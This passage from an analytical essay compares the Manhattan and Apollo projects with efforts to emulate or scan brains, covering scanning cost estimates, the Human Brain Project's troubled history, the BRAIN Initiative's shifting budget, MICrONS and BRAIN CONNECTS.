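An emulation that slowly drifted from the original person would give no such clear signal. Researchers could not agree on whether Eon Systems had uploaded a fly. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, one participant feared "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a team adjusts a bad model until it fits the recordings so well that nobody notices its flaws.

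A brain map would be easier to judge, because proofreaders can measure its error rate, but somebody would still have to decide how complete it must be. The leaders of the Human Genome Project declared it finished in 2003 with about 8 per cent of the genome still unread, and another group filled in the gaps nearly two decades later.

Implant companies can measure how fast a patient moves a cursor or produces words. Supporters of merging want a person and a machine to think better together than either could alone, which is harder to measure.

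The target for AI is less clear than the call for a race implies. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard well before the second, so Congress might not know when its programme had succeeded.

Judging alignment work may be harder still. In a reply quoted beneath the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky wrote that present institutions cannot tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus", and would not solve the problem even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. If he is right, a Manhattan Project for alignment could spend its whole budget without anyone learning whether it was making progress. This is one of his reasons for wanting to make people more intelligent first.

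### Dividing the work

Apollo's managers could contract out most of the work. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. The same site's *The Program Management Concept* describes how IBM supplied the instruments for the Saturn rockets while other companies built the stages and engines, with help from more than 250 subcontractors. The number of NASA purchases and contracts rose from roughly 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 by 1965.

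The arrangement worked because engineers could specify what each part had to do before anyone built it. Even so, NASA's managers had trouble getting groups with different priorities to cooperate.

Scanning a brain would be very easy to split up, since thousands of microscopes can image different pieces at once. Dalrymple's project would start with 6 microscopes, then build 60, then 600, and fix problems at each stage. The difficult part is working out beforehand what the scan must record. Participants in the dialogue expected finding out what a model lacked to be among the hardest steps to automate, and ten times as many technicians would not find a missing mechanism ten times as fast.

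Neural integration has a similar limit. Separate companies can develop electrodes, decoders and surgical robots, but enrolling more patients does not shorten the years of safety testing.

AI developers have fewer such delays because they don't have to wait for living tissue. They can spread a training run across tens of thousands of processors and test many ideas at once.

### One customer

The US government paid for the bomb and the Moon landing, and was the only major customer for both. A 2010 study of climate policy, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, points out that neither project needed individuals and firms to adopt its technology widely.

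Energy research did need them to, and the new technology had to be affordable and clean. One of its best-known failures was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body that supported fuel projects too risky for industry. It closed in 1986 after oil prices fell, amid environmental concerns and a loss of political support.

Emulation fits this condition best of the three routes. If the aim is a small team of trusted copies, one government or rich donor could pay for them without any other buyers. Neural integration fits it worst because its supporters want ordinary people to keep up with AI. Hundreds of millions of people would have to accept the device, and someone would have to pay for each one.

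Companies already build de novo AI for businesses, governments and the public, so a government programme would have to work with that industry or take it over. Government money would make less difference than it did for the Manhattan Project in 1942, because private investors are already spending far more.

### A human scan beside Apollo and AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Not all of it is for AI, but the total is more than twice the cost of the entire Apollo programme. Chessen and Martell equate Apollo's 0.4 per cent of GDP with about $100 billion a year today, and the four companies' planned spending is about seven times that. Chessen and Martell describe 0.4 per cent as an annual level, though Stine gives it only for the peak year.

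The table sets estimates for scanning a human brain against both totals.

| Method or budget | Cost | Compared with Apollo | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscopes that do not exist yet | $1–4 billion | About 0.3–1.3% | Half a day to 2 days |
| Synchrotron beamlines (Dalrymple) | $3 billion | 1% | 1.5 days |
| Complete human map (*State of Brain Emulation 2025*) | $100 billion | 32% | 7 weeks |
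| 600,000 light-sheet microscopes (Dalrymple) | $120 billion | 39% | 8 weeks |
| Electron microscopes at Wellcome's prices | $480–720 billion | 1.6–2.3 times as much | 8–12 months |

Society could therefore afford a scan at any of these prices if enough people wanted one. But the cheapest estimates depend on equipment or shortcuts that nobody has shown to work, and none of these budgets would cover turning the scan into a working mind. An emulation programme would also face strong competition from AI companies. With Apollo's whole budget spread over the same 14 years, it would have about $22 billion a year, an amount four AI companies are spending every 11 days.

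### The best defence of the analogy

Critics sometimes make the historical projects look better planned than they were. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project ended up costing about 15 times that. A strict reviewer in January 1942 could have rejected it because nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction.

Supporters of emulation can fairly conclude that a crash programme can begin without all the answers. Their field is also so small that nobody knows what it could achieve with large-scale funding.

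The defence works best for the parts of emulation that most resemble engineering. A complete mouse connectome is a good candidate, because researchers could measure its accuracy, many laboratories could share the work, and one funder could pay for it. The case is much weaker for a human mind that can learn, because that requires biological rules that nobody yet knows, and their discovery can't be commissioned. People who use the analogy also choose their examples with hindsight, citing the Moon landing but seldom the Synthetic Fuels Corporation or Europe's troubled Human Brain Project.

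Roosevelt committed to building an atomic bomb in stages. He gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, the same month physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. A funder who followed his example would pay now for several competing attempts to emulate a worm or a fly, and hold back the $100 billion for a human brain until an emulated animal could remember what the living one had learned and keep learning.

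## What large public brain programmes have delivered

Governments have run several large brain research programmes, all with budgets far smaller than Apollo's. Their record gives some evidence about whether money and central organisation could speed up emulation.

| Programme | Dates | Public money | Aim | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–2023 | €607 million, of €1 billion planned | At first a simulated human brain, later shared digital tools | One consortium, with 155 institutions in 19 countries |
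| BRAIN Initiative (US) | Since 2013 | $2.5 billion in 2022–2026 alone | Tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain | Grants managed by ten institutes |
| MICrONS (US) | 2016–2025 | About $100 million | A map of 1 mm³ of cortex, and better machine learning | Three teams with a fixed target |
| BRAIN CONNECTS (US) | Since 2023 | $150 million planned over five years | Cheaper ways to map whole brains | 11 grants |

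BRAIN CONNECTS is part of the BRAIN Initiative, which also helped pay for MICrONS. Sources disagree about how much of the European programme's €607 million came from the EU. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published by Nature in 2023, reports that €406 million did, while the official evaluation describes the full amount as EU funding.

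### Blue Brain and Markram's promise

Blue Brain, a Swiss project that the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, was the first large attempt to simulate a mammal's brain. According to Schons, it produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder than expected. One of its models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the roughly 200 million in a rat's brain. The modellers also had to assume much of the wiring, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail measures about a cubic millimetre.

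According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, Markram announced in a 2009 TED talk that he would build a "detailed, realistic" computer model of the human brain. He argued that animal experiments could reveal only so much about people, and that the model would lead to better treatments for mental disorders. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, with Markram as director, as one of its first two "flagship" research programmes. Markram said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

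The grant proposal was more cautious. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the official evaluation, quotes the proposal as aiming to build shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The proposal put the infrastructure first and set no date for the emulation. But the public heard Markram's version, which may have won the project its funding. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told *Nature* it was not clear that anyone would have funded it "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

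Markram's goal required far more data than existed. In 2013 the only complete wiring map of a nervous system was that of a worm with 302 neurons, so anyone modelling a human brain cell by cell would have had to guess nearly every connection.

### The 2014 revolt

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July more than 150 scientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was off course, too narrow and badly governed, and demanded a transparent review. If a review could not fix these problems, they wanted the Commission and member states to spend the roughly €100 million a year on neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants to individual researchers. They promised to boycott the project's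 partner programmes if the Commission refused.

The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reports that more than 500 people had signed within three days, and that critics thought scientists needed more basic research before they could usefully model the brain. Another signatory, Zach Mainen, complained in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the Commission had bought a computing project with no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works.

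The Human Brain Project's members replied to the open letter that their "fundamental objective" was to serve researchers in neuroscience, medicine and computing, as quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. This aim was much closer to the grant proposal than to Markram's promise.

The critics won most of what they wanted. Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that a Commission review panel had repeated some of their complaints. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. A month later, a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project recommended that it set fewer and more achievable goals, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and fund outside groups. Markram's explanation was that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

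The project then concentrated on software and data. In 2016 it launched six platforms, including ones for brain simulation and robotics. It spent much of its remaining time combining them into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data, models and the computing power to run them.

### What the Human Brain Project left behind

The project never simulated a whole human brain. Its best-known product is a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain areas, based on post-mortem tissue from several people. Its scientists also built a model of CA1, part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Software generated this model from microscope images, so it is not a connectome with each synapse traced.

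Some work on brain-like computers bears directly on emulation. Pipa and colleagues say that today's supercomputers typically take several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed brain network. SpiNNaker, a machine with many small processors, was the first to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex in real time. BrainScaleS, which uses analogue circuits, runs small networks about 10,000 times as fast as real neurons, but nobody has shown that it could keep up that speed with a network the size of a brain. Other projects had designed both machines before 2013, but the Human Brain Project paid for second versions and for software that let outside researchers use the machines.

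The most advanced medical result is a "digital twin" of an epilepsy patient's brain, which combines the patient's scans with a general brain model and helps surgeons find where seizures start. A French trial recruited 356 patients to test whether using these twins makes surgery more successful, and its results were still pending in July 2024. The twins represent the combined activity of large groups of neurons. A twin might predict how a seizure spreads, but it has none of the patient's memories or reasoning and is very far from an emulation.

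The official evaluation is strongly positive. The panel credits the project with a "paradigm" of digital neuroscience and more than 3,000 publications, and notes that it exceeded nine of its own 15 targets. EBRAINS had about 8,500 users from 1,500 institutions by September 2023, though the panel warns that these figures may include people who logged in only once. The detailed chapters are more critical. Few people used the hospital data-sharing platform that the project had worked on since its early years. The panel describes the work on brain-inspired AI as "quite fragmented" and says it had little direct impact on applications. The robotics researchers only partly connected their work with the brain modelling.

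EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes its five evaluators as independent scientists, but all five had taken part in official reviews of the Human Brain Project while it was running, and the interviews they list were with people inside it. They judged the project against its own objectives and those of the flagship scheme, whereas the 2014 protesters had asked whether ordinary grants would do more for neuroscience, a question that is still open.

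Critics within the field were harsher. Fred Wolf, a theorist and longtime opponent of the project who had signed the letter and left, told Nature that he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years of work. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was just as disappointed: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

The project's defenders reply that it is unfair to keep judging it by the promise of a simulated brain, which its revised plan had dropped. The project built the shared tools that this plan called for. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, calls EBRAINS valuable and says similar platforms elsewhere lack its scale. This is a good defence of the people who ran the project after 2015, but a weaker one of the decision to fund it, since the promise probably helped to win the money and the dispute it caused damaged the project for years. Pipa and colleagues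 admit that the early troubles still divide the field.

The failure also says little about whether anyone could emulate a human brain, because the project never had the data for a serious attempt.

Funding for the tools has been uncertain. In March 2023 the European Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It granted the money in January 2024, but only until 2026.

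### The BRAIN Initiative

The Obama administration announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked Congress for $4.5 billion over 12 years, and that the plan had no central model for everyone to work towards. Ten NIH institutes manage the initiative and fund many separate projects. A disappointing project therefore does little damage to the rest, but success is hard to define for the programme as a whole.

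The BRAIN Initiative's products include a 2023 atlas of cell types in the mouse brain, based on a survey of more than 32 million cells. The programme also funds eight public archives, which hold nearly 14 petabytes of data according to NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small study in which researchers programmed brain implants in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder to detect activity linked to fear and respond with stimulation. Montojo heads the Dana Foundation, a private partner of the initiative, so the article is an advocate's account.

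The programme's funding has been much less steady than its science. The table shows its budget in millions of dollars. The 2026 figure comes from the Society for Neuroscience bulletin *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), and the others come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*.

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
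| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave the programme temporary extra money in yearly amounts fixed in advance. When that money rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut the regular budget by $238 million. The total reached a record, but the programme now depended on money that was certain to shrink. When the temporary money shrank, Congress did not restore the regular budget, and the total fell by more than half in two years.

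The Cures Act money ends with the 2026 fiscal year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for a regular budget of $468 million in 2027, the same as in 2022. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that federal spending is frozen at last year's levels until 11 December. If the regular budget stays at $234 million and nothing replaces the Cures Act money, the programme will have about a third of its 2023 funding.

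Researchers also have less time to plan their applications. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a call for teams of three to six investigators, worth around $1 million a year. The NIH published it on 31 August and gave applicants 38 days. "A month is crazy," said a scientist who had won funding before. The investigators must coordinate closely, which is hard to arrange in that time.

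### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

MICrONS had a much narrower target than the Human Brain Project, and reached it. The researchers recorded activity across a cubic millimetre of visual cortex while showing video clips to mice whose neurons lit up when they fired. They then sliced and photographed the tissue in 12-hour shifts for 12 days in a row, and AI programs and human proofreaders traced the cells. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) reports that the project involved more than 150 scientists and took over seven years. The team published ten papers in April 2025 and made 1.6 petabytes of data available online.

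The dataset is particularly useful for emulation because it records wiring and activity in the same piece of brain. Researchers can use it to test whether a neuron's shape and connections predict when it fires. Although the dataset is finished, people have proofread only a small part of the map, so the connectome is not yet complete.

MICrONS has made much less progress on its other aim, improving machine learning. The NIH announcement reports that the team built and tested deep-learning models that predict how the visual cortex processes what a mouse sees, which is a contribution to neuroscience. The announcement mentions no AI system that works better because of the map, and most of the help it describes went from AI to neuroscience, with AI tracing the neurons. Someone may still find a useful algorithm in the data, but so far MICrONS gives little support to the fear that mapping cortex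 speeds up AI.

The programme's methods could be worth more than its map, because they may have made later maps cheaper. Schons says most of the $100 million went on the wiring map, and thinks better methods might now produce a comparable dataset for between $500,000 and $5 million per cubic millimetre.

### BRAIN CONNECTS and the Harvard cuts

BRAIN CONNECTS is intended to follow MICrONS and move towards mapping whole brains. NINDS, one of the NIH institutes that run the BRAIN Initiative, announced the first 11 grants, to teams from more than 40 universities and institutions. Five projects develop electron microscopy for mapping the mouse brain, three use genetic barcodes to trace neurons, and three trace the larger fibre pathways in people and other primates. Like the Manhattan Project, the programme funds several methods at once. Its main aim is to make brain maps cheap enough for many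 laboratories to produce.

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the grants, both led by Harvard. According to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*, the two grants had provided $4.4 million the year before, about 15 per cent of the whole programme's average planned yearly spending. The teams planned to map ten cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, which is a fiftieth of a mouse brain but ten times the volume MICrONS covered. One of the investigators, Ila Fiete, described the project as a technical proof that mapping the whole mouse brain was within reach.

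The decision was part of a dispute over alleged discrimination and antisemitism at Harvard, in which the administration had frozen or ended more than $3.2 billion in grants and contracts. It was unrelated to the quality of the science. It also harmed researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google, who shared the work. Harvard and Princeton were already building the microscopes. Harvard offered to cover up to 80 per cent of lost grant money until June 2026, and the researchers looked into moving the grant to another institution.

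Programmes in other countries could make the field less dependent on American politics. Japan launched one at about the same time as Europe's Human Brain Project and hopes to run it for 15 years. China's began in 2021, so it has had only half as long as the Human Brain Project to produce results.

### Smaller and private projects

The fruit fly maps came from groups much smaller than the Human Brain Project. FlyWire, a consortium co-led by the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, published its wiring diagram of the female fly's brain in October 2024 and let anyone use it. Shiu and colleagues' feeding model and Eon Systems' virtual fly both depend on that kind of shared data. The privately funded Janelia Research Campus worked with Google on the map of the male fly.

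The NIH counts FlyWire among the BRAIN Initiative's own projects, and MICrONS, a government programme, relied heavily on the privately founded Allen Institute, so these projects are not evidence that private projects do better than public ones. The fly teams also had an easier job, because a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Their success therefore cannot show that a small team would have managed what the Human Brain Project could not.

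For the next stage, Zanichelli and colleagues favour focused research organisations, a newer kind of non-profit team that works like a start-up, usually for a limited time, to build one tool or dataset. They argue that these teams and specialised start-ups may suit work that needs a lot of engineering and close coordination, provided they have reliable long-term funding. Academic laboratories would continue alongside them. The argument makes sense, because academics advance their careers more through discoveries and papers than through years of improving a microscope or a tracing program.

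There is still little evidence for the focused research organisation model. E11 Bio is one such organisation, and its barcodes work on small samples, but no such organisation has yet mapped a whole brain. People behind the barcoding method have suggested that $150 million and three years might produce several mouse connectomes, whereas Schons budgets about $200 million for the first one and $300 million to $500 million for several. A funder could learn a lot about the model by paying for the attempt they suggest.

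The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that funding for large collaborations has grown over the past 10 to 15 years, and that researchers disagree about whether this is productive.

### What made the difference

Anyone could check whether the successful mapping projects had delivered, for example by seeing whether a cubic millimetre had been imaged. This is their clearest difference from the Human Brain Project, whose later targets, such as how many institutions used its platform, measured activity more than progress in understanding the brain. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who signed the 2014 letter, said that the project's goal was basically "to understand the brain", without a list of reasonable questions to answer.

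The mapping projects also collected the data they needed, while Markram proposed to build the model before the data existed. This difference probably matters more than the size of the budget. An extra billion euros in 2013 would have paid for faster computers and more programmers, but the modellers would still have had to guess how the neurons were connected.

Open sharing does not explain why some programmes succeeded and others failed, since the Human Brain Project shared its tools too. It does help to explain why even a disappointing programme can leave something useful behind. The effect of steady funding is harder to judge. The Human Brain Project was funded for ten years, although its laboratories had to compete for money in each of four phases, and this support did not make up for a bad plan. The Harvard cuts show that good work can stop when it loses funding.

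These lessons come from only a few programmes, and goals that are easy to measure are often easier to reach. A funder who paid only for measurable products might get excellent maps but never learn how to build minds from them. Ngai defends collecting data without a grand target, saying that big science need not mean "moonshots", particularly if nobody is sure how to reach the main goal.

Schons proposes several smaller programmes instead of a single large one:

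- **An accurate emulation of an insect or a larval fish**, for about $100 million. Most of this would pay for recording and mapping the brains of 50 animals.
- **Software that replaces human proofreaders**, for $5 million to $50 million.
- **A test of whether a brain's structure predicts its activity**, for $50 million to $100 million.

Together they would cost $155 million to $250 million, less than half of what the Human Brain Project received. Each would produce a result that outsiders could check, and researchers can already collect most of the data for the first. But even Schons's insect budget leaves out the extra experiments needed on how connections grow and disappear and how neuromodulators interact, because their cost is too uncertain to estimate.
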